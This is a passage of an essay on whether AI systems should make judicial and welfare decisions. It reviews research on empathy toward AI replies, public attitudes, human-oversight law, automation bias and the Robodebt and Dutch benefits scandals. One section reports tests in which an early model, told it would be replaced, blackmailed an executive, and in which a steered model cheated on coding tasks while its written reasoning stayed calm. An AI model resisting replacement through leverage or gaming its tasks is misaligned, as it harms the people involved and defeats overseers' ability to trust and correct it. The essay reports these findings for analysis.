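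Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, rejects this objection even though he opposes AI judges on other grounds. He accepts that human judges must be able to change places with the people they judge, but he thinks this requirement serves further ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve another way. If the point is to keep penalties humane, for example, it may be enough that the citizens who write a model's instructions would have to live under its decisions.

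The claim about mercy also needs more support. Being at risk of the same penalty may help a human judge be merciful in Nussbaum's sense, but it isn't obviously part of what mercy is. If it were, a judge could not show mercy to someone whose situation she could never share.

Christine Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that anyone facing a life-changing decision, such as a prison sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what it means for a human life and takes responsibility for it. She calls this bearing the moral weight. She thinks a machine's decision denies people this kind of respect, even when human experts agree that the decision is correct. People who hand over such decisions also give up responsibility for their own society and stop using the abilities needed to exercise it.

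Many human decisions would fail this test too, since an official who signs forty refusals in a morning does not bear the weight of each. Susienka could answer that the official should be given fewer files, and she does worry that turning to AI means giving up on people's capacity to improve. She limits her conclusion to certain high-stakes decisions and wants public debate to determine which. A decision about one month's benefit may not seem to qualify, unless the claimant would lose her home without the money.

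*Why care resists coding* (2026) draws a similar line in medicine. It objects mainly to AI that takes over a clinician's interactions with patients, and accepts that AI may help a clinician who remains accountable for what she tells patients.

### Does a language model really have no emotions?

The arguments from understanding and caring rest on the assumption that a language model has no emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) show in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that this assumption needs some qualification. They work for Anthropic and looked for functional emotions in one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Functional emotions are internal states that shape a model's behaviour as an emotion would shape a person's. The researchers do not claim that the model feels anything.

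The way language models are trained gives us reason to expect such states. A model learns by predicting text that people wrote, and because an angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, keeping track of emotions helps it predict what comes next. Developers then train it to play the part of a helpful assistant, and it may use what it has learned about people's emotions in that role.

A model turns each piece of text it processes into a long list of numbers. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for patterns in these numbers that go with particular emotions. They chose 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each. They fed the stories back into the model, recorded the numbers, and averaged them for each emotion. Then they subtracted the average across all the emotions. For example, if one of the numbers averaged 5 in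 the sad stories and 2 across all the emotions, the result for "sad" would be 3. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text. The list that remains for each emotion is its "emotion vector".

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user tells the model how many milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol he has taken for his back, and the researchers changed only that number. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

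To see whether the patterns affect behaviour, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64. They converted its choices into Elo ratings, the chess-style scores that FACET also uses. The activity "be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" pattern tended to have higher ratings (correlation .71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to have lower ones (−.74).

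These correlations could have arisen even if the patterns influenced nothing. The researchers therefore artificially strengthened a pattern while the model read half of the activities, a technique called steering. Strengthening "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered them by 303. Under the usual Elo formula, an activity that had won half its contests with an unchanged rival would win about 77% of them with "blissful" strengthened and about 15% with "hostile" strengthened. Across the 35 patterns tested, those most closely linked with preferences at the start also tended to shift them most, with a correlation of .85.

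This is good evidence that the patterns can influence what the model chooses. It is weaker evidence of how much they do so in ordinary use, because the researchers added each pattern at a high strength, half that of the model's typical internal activity. Steering may also change how the model interprets an option. With "blissful" added, it might interpret "format data into tables" as describing something pleasant.

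Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their results do not imply any subjective experience. They found no lasting neural activity that would amount to the assistant's mood. The emotion patterns they did find mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, which may be the user's or a story character's. They add that the same method could find patterns for hunger or soreness. A language model has no stomach or muscles, so it could have these patterns without being hungry or sore. Likewise, finding a pattern for an emotion doesn't show that the model has the emotion.

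Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see its models, and outsiders cannot examine Claude's inner workings to repeat the experiments. Researchers can look for similar patterns in models whose inner workings are public. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) examines how the patterns relate to one another in a model not yet trained to act as an assistant. It cites work by van der Ben and colleagues, also from 2026, on emotion vectors in open-source models. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) presents evidence of emotion vectors in models that process pictures as well as text, and tests steering across different models. It lists dependence on the source material among its limitations. Such work can show whether Anthropic's findings hold more widely, but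 finding the same patterns elsewhere would not show that any model feels something.

The Tylenol test matters most to the argument from understanding because it makes it harder to say that a model only matches words, such as "funeral" with "waiver". It does not address Misselhorn's condition, which concerns what an emotion is like for the one who has it. The steering results bear on the argument from caring, since they show that a model can have something like preferences, influenced by something like emotions. But choosing one activity over another in a test is very different from caring whether a claimant can pay her rent.

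Another experiment suggests that more emotion-like behaviour would not always be welcome. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes tests in which an early version of the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that another system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of the tests. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised this rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. Anthropic says that the released version rarely behaves this way. The assistant had something of its own to lose in this scenario, as an artificially vulnerable machine would, and when it used blackmail it acted against another person's interests.

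The researchers also gave the model programming tasks that it could complete only by cheating. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made it cheat more often, but sometimes its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. This is a practical problem for Volokh's proposal to judge a program by the reasons it offers. A refusal letter could persuade an expert panel while omitting a factor that changed the decision, as a human judge's opinion can. With a model, though, a researcher with access to its inner workings can weaken the pattern, rerun the case and see whether the answer changes.

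## Do the people affected want a human to decide?

The claimant may have her own opinion about who should read her letter. She may want good treatment, which means a prompt and correct decision, delivered in a letter that doesn't make a bad month worse. She may also want to be heard, which means that a person reads what happened and takes it in. A program might treat her well, but most people would say that nobody had heard her.

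Weizenbaum had no data on how people react when they take their troubles to a machine. Psychologists have since collected a lot, but much of it concerns comforting messages rather than official decisions.

### Who wrote the message?

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, had people describe a difficult situation in their lives and gave each of them a reply written by either Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat or a person. The researchers also varied what they told recipients about the author, so some people read a chatbot's reply believing a person had written it. This let the researchers separate the effect of the words from the effect of who recipients were told had written them.

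The chatbot's words made people feel more heard, but the AI label reduced that feeling enough to cancel the advantage. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) point out in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* that when the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by the chatbot and the human.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, studied the label more closely, in nine studies with 6,282 people. In one study, 725 people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. An AI model wrote every reply, but the researchers told half the participants that it came from another person and the other half that it came from an AI. Those in the "human" group rated the reply as more empathic, with an effect size of 0.34, meaning the gap between the two groups'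 averages was 0.34 times the typical spread of individual scores. With a gap that size, someone from the "human" group would give a higher rating than someone from the "AI" group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (Zhao, 2025), a Stanford class project that was not peer reviewed, found the same result with a newer model. Its effect size was 0.47, based on ratings from 272 people. With so few people, the increase from 0.34 could easily be chance. Both groups gave the replies more than 8 out of 10 on average, so the AI label made a warm message seem only slightly less warm. The label had little effect on ratings of how well the author understood the participant, but more on ratings of whether the author shared the participant's feelings and cared, the qualities that critics say a machine lacks.

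A larger set of experiments, reported in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), appears to conflict with this. The researchers collected 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4. In the first experiment, 641 participants each rated five of these on five-point scales. GPT-4's advice averaged 4.02 for overall quality and the human advice 3.58, and labelling the advice as human or AI made no significant difference. But nearly a third of the original participants could not remember what they had been told about the author, so the researchers excluded them and ran a second experiment, with 500 people, that showed the label on every page. In that experiment, advice labelled as human scored 3.91 and advice labelled as AI 3.60.

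Festor and colleagues conclude that the evidence for a bias against AI-labelled text is limited. That conclusion depends partly on their unusually strict threshold, since they counted a result only if chance would produce it less than 1% of the time. At the usual 5%, they would also have found that the label lowered the quality ratings in the first experiment and all four ratings in the second. Their participants were also judging advice to somebody else, and a person who has just described her own brother's death may care more about who is answering.

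Replies from trained people are not always received better than replies from AI. In experiments with 556 people, Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that readers rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew which replies came from AI. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support after verbal harassment, people felt more heard after a language model's replies than after those of human experts, with an effect size of 0.82. The experts did no better on this measure than people without their training. An official's refusal letter, which is usually made up of standard paragraphs, would probably do worse than replies from either the model or the experts.

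Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, gave people the same medical advice labelled as the work of a human, an AI, or both together. Readers found it more empathic and more reliable when the label named only a human. They rated advice labelled as joint work no higher than advice labelled as AI.

### What people choose

In most of these experiments the researchers assigned the author, whereas people in ordinary life can often choose where to seek support. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose repeatedly between two decks of cards, marked "HUMAN" and "AI". The labels were true. In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in situations such as arriving at their parents' house and finding that their father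 had died. In the fourth, they described events from their own lives and later received replies written for them.

| Study | People | Chose a human | AI's lead in ratings of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagined events, replies by student assistants | 152 | 57% | 0.89 |
| 2. The same, with college students | 196 | 58% | 0.83 |
| 3. Imagined events, specially selected human replies | 195 | 62% | 0.18 |
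| 4. Participants' own experiences | 148 | 58% | 0.26 |

The last column gives points on a seven-point scale, for overall quality in the first study and for empathy in the others. AI's lead fell to 0.18 points when the human replies came from crisis responders or had been chosen for their quality. Much of the lead in the first two studies therefore probably reflects how well a few student assistants wrote. Participants also chose the source each time, so they may have picked AI for the kind of trouble it handles well, which would raise its ratings.

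People preferred a human, but they chose one only a little more than half the time. About a quarter of the participants in the first and fourth studies chose AI most of the time. However, when Rubin and colleagues offered an immediate AI reply or a later human one, participants were willing to wait considerably longer for the human reply.

Perry's explanation, that empathy is valuable because it takes effort, gets mixed support. Participants who thought a reply had taken more effort felt more cared for. But participants on average thought the AI had made more effort than the people had, perhaps because its replies were more thorough.

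Outside the laboratory, many people already use AI for emotional support and conversation. Festor and colleagues cite 2025 surveys in which a third of people in Britain had used AI for emotional support and 52% of American teenagers regularly used it as a conversation partner. These people chose to use a chatbot and could stop at any time, but someone claiming benefits has to deal with the benefit office and needs its money for rent, however kind its replies are.

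### Letting a machine decide

Older research on decisions found strong resistance to machines. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies in which people objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decision turned out well. The objection was linked to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. People were more accepting when the machine only gave advice or was described as more expert, but their aversion was hard to remove.

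Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge identified a more specific worry in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They offered students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when a doctor would carry it out and about 26% when a computer would, although the researchers described the two as similarly accurate. People feared that a computer would overlook what was unusual about them, and those who considered themselves more unusual resisted more. The resistance disappeared when the computer's care was described as personalized. It also disappeared when the patient was somebody else, apparently because people thought a computer could deal with the average patient but didn't consider themselves average.

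In *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (2020), David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon found that people considered a personnel decision less fair when it was attributed to an algorithm than when the same decision was attributed to a manager. Their four laboratory experiments involved 798 people, and a fifth experiment involved 1,654 people in an organization. Participants thought the algorithm reduced a person to numbers and left out the context, so they assumed it had worked from poorer information.

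The claimant could reasonably have the same fear of a program that sees only the date of her report. But these studies came out before the public had used chatbots that can read a whole letter and respond to its details, and participants were probably picturing something more like a credit score. Their worry applies less to language models, though models that fail to detect concealed feelings would still miss part of the meaning of some letters.

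In four studies with 2,604 people, Simon Myers and Jim Everett (2025) found that people still trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. Even participants who agreed with an AI's advice expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human who had given the same advice. Participants also expected AI to put the best overall result ahead of the individual's interests, which could worry someone asking for an exception to a rule.

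### A hearing before a machine

Courts have a special reason to care what people think of AI judges, because people are more willing to obey a decision, even one that goes against them, if they think the procedure was fair. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia had members of the public rate legal proceedings led by a human or an AI judge. In both experiments, participants rated the AI-led proceedings as less fair, a difference the researchers call the human-AI fairness gap.

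Giving the litigant a hearing before the AI judge and making the AI's decision easier to understand each narrowed the gap in perceived fairness. Chen and his colleagues think such measures might even close it. But human judges can also hold hearings and explain their decisions, so the relevant comparison for a particular court is with what its own judges do. A benefit office that now decides from paperwork alone and sends a form letter might seem fairer if it used a program that asked the claimant questions and answered hers.

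Participants doubted that the AI would reach an accurate result and consider the case thoroughly. These doubts explained more of the gap than any concern about whether the litigant could speak or whether the judge understood her point of view. Much of their preference for a human was therefore a prediction that a human would do the job better, and evidence that the AI performs well might change it. But they were reading about other people's cases, and someone who has just lost her income might care more about being understood.

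Older research on procedural fairness suggests that people value a chance to speak for more than its effect on the result. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) set students a work goal. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some could give it only afterwards, when it could change nothing, and others had no say. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

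A common explanation is that asking for someone's opinion shows that the group counts her as a member. It is unclear whether a program can show this. A claimant might take the program's questions as a sign that the office wanted to know what had happened, since the staff chose to have it ask. Or she might feel that the office was using it to avoid talking to her.

The same experiment is a reason for an office to be cautious about relying on fairness ratings. The students who spoke too late to influence the goal still felt better about it. A program could likewise invite the claimant to describe her brother's death, reply warmly, and then stop her payment under a setting that ignored everything she had written. She might still feel heard, and her survey response would not show that her account had no effect on the decision.

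### People who would rather have a machine

Some people expect little sympathy from officials. The barrister Zoe McCallum put their case in *I would rather be judged by a robot* (Inforrm, 2026), a speech for a debate among media lawyers, written in the voice of the AI model Claude. According to the speech, an AI judge does not get hungry or have a "difficult morning", and has never called someone without a lawyer "tiresome". In the official statistics it cites, only 1.6% of judges are Black, up from 1.4% ten years earlier, and women hold 30% of senior court posts. The Crown Court had a backlog of 80,000 cases at the end of 2025, and some defendants and complainants wait three to five years for a trial.

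The speech argued one side of a motion, and its views are not necessarily the author's own, according to a note. The joke about hungry judges relies on the parole study, which is disputed, as acknowledged in a footnote. The diversity figures cover only who the judges are, so they aren't evidence of how judges decide. The backlog is a better argument, because waiting years for a humane judge is itself bad treatment. The speech contains no evidence of how many people would choose the robot.

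Experiments suggest that expecting unfairness changes people's preferences. Bigman, Gray and three colleagues (2021) ran four studies with 2,819 people in the United States and Singapore during the COVID-19 pandemic, on decisions about which patients to treat first. Participants who had read about racial or economic inequality in medical outcomes became more favourable to letting an algorithm decide. The studies show that the aversion Bigman and Gray had found earlier depends partly on the human alternative people have in mind. They do not establish that people who have suffered discrimination generally prefer machines, because the researchers changed what participants were thinking about, not what they had experienced.

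Someone who would choose a machine for this reason is also making a prediction, and it may be wrong. A program trained on prejudiced decisions can repeat the prejudice, as the football study suggested. A claimant might avoid an official who dislikes her but be judged by a program that reflects the average attitude of a thousand officials. That would still be an improvement if her official was unusually hostile.

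In a commentary on the speech, Downes (2026) accepts that people are far more biased than machines but says that being judged by a machine still "doesn't feel right". He thinks people sense many variations in a case without being able to name them. This ability would be a reason to trust human judgement if it improved decisions, but the research on formulas gives little sign that it does.

### How much should the preference count?

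People's preferences are weak evidence about the quality of decisions. Most claimants have never compared a program's decisions with an official's, and Longoni's students favoured the doctor even when told that the computer was about as accurate. But people can suggest what to check. If they fear that a program will ignore unusual circumstances, an office can test it on such cases.

The law professor Andrew Keane Woods argues in *Robophobia* (2022) that the preference for human decision-makers is a prejudice, and that it is bad for people. He says it would be a mistake, for example, to reject self-driving cars because one caused a fatal accident. His argument is persuasive for decisions with a measurable result, such as deaths on the road. If a program stopped fewer payments by mistake than officials do, keeping the officials to satisfy public feeling would leave some people without money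 they were owed.

A claimant can want a person to hear her case without believing that a person would be more accurate. Similarly, a bereaved family may want a priest they know to lead the funeral even if a stranger would speak better, and this wouldn't mean they had misjudged the quality of the service. Claimants deserve a say in whether official decisions are similar enough to justify extra cost or delay, because that is a question about values. But this argument doesn't support a claimant who will accept only a white official, because granting her wish would wrong other people, whereas granting a wish for a human wrongs nobody unless it makes others wait.

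The preference may also fade. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales, expects litigants to gain confidence in machine-made decisions as these prove reliable, according to Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026). Wenger and colleagues mention some evidence that good experiences with AI reduce aversion to it. Festor and colleagues suggest that familiarity may explain why they found so little bias. But Zhao found a clear label effect in late 2025, and the two studies differ in too many ways to reveal a trend. To detect one, researchers would need to repeat the same experiment every few years with similar people.

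Even if people become comfortable with machines, their earlier discomfort may have been justified. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* observes that a parent's empathy has value whether or not the child recognizes it, and that therapy could help people who avoid it because they dislike psychologists. The article uses this to defend AI against hostile attitudes, but the reasoning applies equally to friendly ones. If the claimant loses something when nobody reads her letter, she loses it even if she no longer minds.

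An office could let claimants choose between a person and a program, which would suit both those who want a person and those who fear one. The choice would be fairer if both took about the same time, since someone who cannot pay this month's rent will take the faster one, whichever she prefers. In court, the two sides may disagree, as when a tenant who expects the judge to be prejudiced asks for the program and her landlord insists on the judge.

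## Can human oversight supply what a machine lacks?

Few public offices let people choose between an official and a program. Lawmakers have mostly let the program do the work and required a person to oversee it. Human oversight means that a person can review, correct or stop an automated decision. The program could then handle files consistently while the person supplies the understanding and concern it lacks. This would work only if the law required the overseer to supply them and she were able to act on them.

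### What the law asks of the person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorizes. Under the first two exceptions, people can still ask for a human to step in, and they can give their point of view and contest the result.

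The word "solely" matters because an office might try to avoid the rule by having an official sign decisions she has not read. European privacy regulators tried to prevent this in their 2018 guidance, which calls for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Britain has since loosened its own version of Article 22, but the test is still whether a person was meaningfully involved.

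Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware that they may rely on it too much (European Commission, *Article 14*). They must also be able to override its output or stop the system (activeMind.legal). A separate article requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

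These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and education. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they start in August 2028. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties.

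The Act also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has been enforceable since 2 February 2025, according to the law firm CMS (2026). The Act's drafters doubted the science behind such systems because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The ban applies only to systems that use biometric data such as faces and voices, so it doesn't cover a program that detects grief in a claimant's letter.

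California's governor signed a law on 30 September 2026 that takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline a worker. An employer that relies on one "primarily" must have a person corroborate the decision, using either the system's data or other material, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer finds the output "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer can't use it. The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the law does not define "primarily relies", which leaves employers and courts to work out when the duty applies.

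The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example similar to the late earnings report. A system flags an employee as chronically absent, but a reviewer checks the file and finds that she was on protected leave. The employer then cannot use the output to fire her. If she had instead run out of leave and stayed away to look after her dying brother, the timecards would be accurate, and the law would let the reviewer use them to confirm the decision. A thoughtful reviewer might call the output incomplete, but the law does not require her to consider whether firing the employee would be too harsh.

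None of these provisions mentions empathy, compassion or emotional understanding as something the reviewer should contribute. The closest is the GDPR's right to give one's point of view, which at least means that somebody should receive it. When lawmakers do mention emotion, it is to limit machines. From January 2027, a companion Californian law described in the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here!* will prohibit employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer a person's emotional state, with an exception for safety. The reviewer's main task is to check that the machine is right. Her power to override it leaves room for compassion, but she and her employer decide whether she uses it that way.

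### Automation bias

Even checking for mistakes is difficult, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) demonstrated it with students who monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had an automated aid that was usually right, along with accurate gauges to check it against. When the aid failed to point out an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. When it gave a wrong recommendation, they followed it about two-thirds of the time.

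Expertise only partly protects people from following a machine's mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

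Both experiments used questions with a known answer. An official who sees "recommend: recover payment" at the top of a file could miss the line about a funeral, much as the radiologists missed what was in the image, and even if she is very sympathetic, she can't respond to a death she hasn't noticed.

The AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, and it requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers does too little about two causes of the bias, the system's design and the setting in which people use it. An official who has been trained on automation bias but has to clear two hundred files by the evening will probably still accept most of the system's recommendations.

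### Do overseers correct the machine?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, examines 41 such policies. Green concludes from the research that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require. They are poor at judging the quality of an algorithm's advice and at deciding when to depart from it. He also thinks the policies do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system and then blame the staff who were supposed to catch its mistakes.

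Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it, by showing that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. They would then have to submit the proposal to democratic review. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an online essay, recommends the same approach for European law. Agencies would still need reviewers, but they would have to test whether those reviewers catch mistakes instead of assuming that they do.

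Some of the best evidence on overrides comes from American bail hearings. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

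The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to vivid events. The other judges' stronger reactions resemble those of the participants who moved Sheri Summers up the waiting list. Nobody measured the judges' empathy, so it is unclear whether it helped the successful 10%. If it did, it probably helped by leading them to ask useful questions.

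This is a test of prediction, though, and some overrides have another purpose. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied judges in Virginia who received risk scores when sentencing offenders. Young people tend to get high scores because they reoffend more, but judges were often lenient towards them anyway. Those decisions look like mistakes if they are treated as predictions, but a judge who thinks youth makes someone less blameworthy would defend them as mercy. A benefit office needs to decide which kind of override it wants before it can assess how well its officials use them.

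The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI system. In a study published in 2025, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. Both groups were equally likely to follow the advice, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

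Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first two, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. In the second, people also followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that the civil servants were more alert to discrimination because a national scandal about childcare benefits had just broken.

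In these results, people accept bad advice from machines in some settings and reject good advice in others, usually because they can't tell good advice from bad.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a computer program to demand money from people who had received welfare benefits. The scheme, known as Robodebt, is a hard case because the program appears to have done what critics of machine decisions fear. A royal commission led by former judge Catherine Holmes reported on the scheme in 2023.

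The program compared the fortnightly earnings people reported to the welfare office with the yearly income the tax office had recorded. If the two did not match, it sent the person a request to explain. If she did not reply, or could not find payslips from several years earlier, it spread her yearly income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from that.

Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, when she earns nothing. The program divides A$13,000 by the year's 26 fortnights and gets A$500 for each, including the 13 when she was on benefits. It then treats her as having hidden A$500 a fortnight and sends her a demand to repay some of her benefits.

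Before the scheme, compliance officers investigated mismatches themselves, often by asking employers for payroll records. The government automated the comparison, the letters and much of the calculation, and left claimants to investigate. Cases rose from around 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. According to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021, the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it.

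People noticed the problem at every stage. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law, but the cabinet papers proposing the scheme left this out. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw that the debts were often wrong and wrote to senior managers about it in 2017. She told the commission that staff no longer made the checks they had once made before raising a debt. Also in 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove that a debt existed. The department neither appealed his decisions nor changed the scheme. It stopped averaging only in late 2019, when it faced a Federal Court case it could not defend.

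Holmes called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In her report, she traced it to decisions by ministers and senior officials, some of whom had reason to know it was unlawful.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, people remained involved in decisions about childcare benefits, and the results were still disastrous. The tax office wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud or demanded that they repay years of benefits. Many lost their homes or their savings. A parliamentary committee described the affair in its 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned a few weeks later.

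From 2013, a self-learning program gave Dutch childcare benefit applications a risk score and sent the riskiest ones to an official for checking. The Dutch data protection authority found that the program used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk indicator, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials were not told why the program had selected a file. Without that information, an official cannot judge whether the selection was justified, and may assume that it was.

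But the program only chose whom to check, and officials decided what happened next. In some of the worst cases, a team of investigators, not the program, chose the targets. They suspected particular childcare agencies and stopped payments to all the parents who used them, innocent or not.

The tax office also applied an all-or-nothing rule. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves, and those who could not prove they had paid their full share had to repay the whole benefit. Suppose a year's childcare cost €10,000, of which the state paid 90%, or €9,000, and a mother could prove payments of €9,700 but not the last €300. Under the rule, she had to repay the full €9,000. If the tax office had instead reduced her benefit in proportion to the payments she could prove, she would have been entitled to 90% of €9,700, or €8,730, and would have owed €270.

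Officials could see what this did to families. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, wrote in a 2017 memo that the office had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. The National Ombudsman criticized the office's conduct the same year. The tax office maintained that the law required the harsh calculation, and the law had no general hardship clause that would have let officials make exceptions. The country's highest administrative court supported this reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed a proportionate calculation.

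### Machines or orders?

Under Robodebt, people no longer had anyone whose job was to find out what had really happened and who could drop the debt if it was wrong. Compassion alone would not have prevented these debts. Kind clerks would have produced the same ones if the department had ordered them to average everyone's income and forbidden them to check, and so would a program that could feel sorry for people.

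A lack of feeling explains the Dutch affair even less well, because officials and judges with ordinary emotions took part throughout. They followed a rule that made hardship irrelevant, inside an organization that was looking for fraud. An overseer's feelings can help people only if she is allowed to act on them.

Still, in both countries the technology made a bad policy bigger and harder to question. Automation let the Australian government pursue as many people in a week as it had once pursued in a year, and it removed the conversations in which staff might have learned that a debt was wrong. The Dutch program directed suspicion at foreigners, and the people who acted on its results could not see the reasons for them.

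Taylor, Carney and Palmen each saw an injustice and objected at some risk to their standing, which neither program did. This is a good reason to keep people involved, and their written objections later helped the inquiries establish who knew what. But none of the three stopped the harm while it was going on. Carney came closest by cancelling debts, but only for the few people who appealed to him.

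### A judge changes his mind

The judge Sir Geoffrey Vos has tried to work out which decisions must stay human, and has changed his answer in less than two years. His starting position, in the November 2024 *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?* (Vos, 2024), was that decisions lie on a spectrum. It ran from mechanical ones, such as the amount of a pension or benefit, to "peculiarly human" ones, such as whether to take a child from its parents or turn off life support, and how much emotional distress should reduce a sentence.

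Vos thought most people would find it inconceivable to let a machine make the second kind of decision, because it depends on empathy. He suggested a fundamental right to have a human give real consideration to any decision that requires "empathy or emotional intelligence". Such a right would add what the existing laws leave out. He admitted that it would be hard to say which decisions qualify. In the case of the late report, for example, an office could easily classify both working out the overpayment and deciding whether to reclaim it as benefit calculations, though only the first is arithmetic.

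Six months later, in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Vos, 2025), he called his earlier claim "perhaps too unequivocal". Others had persuaded him that some parents or relatives might prefer a machine to take the emotion out of a decision about custody or the end of a life. He still thought human judges were special, because machines can't actually show mercy or sympathy, and because a court is the last place where a person can challenge a decision. He doubted that an AI could be the "independent and impartial tribunal" that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees, though he could see both sides. In October, in *What a difference a year makes* (Vos, 2025), he also worried that law made by machines might no longer develop alongside human thought.

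By 2026 Vos was relying mainly on consent to determine which cases machines could decide. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (Vos, 2026), an April lecture, he predicted that machines would decide or guide many routine cases, at first only when both sides agreed. He wanted people to give up a human judge only with fully informed consent, and only after Parliament had changed the law. In August, in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (Vos, 2026), he based this position on the rule of law, arguing that machine-made judicial decisions are acceptable if the parties freely agree to them, but that courts should not impose them on anyone else. His argument now rests on people's right to a human judge, whether or not their case calls for empathy.

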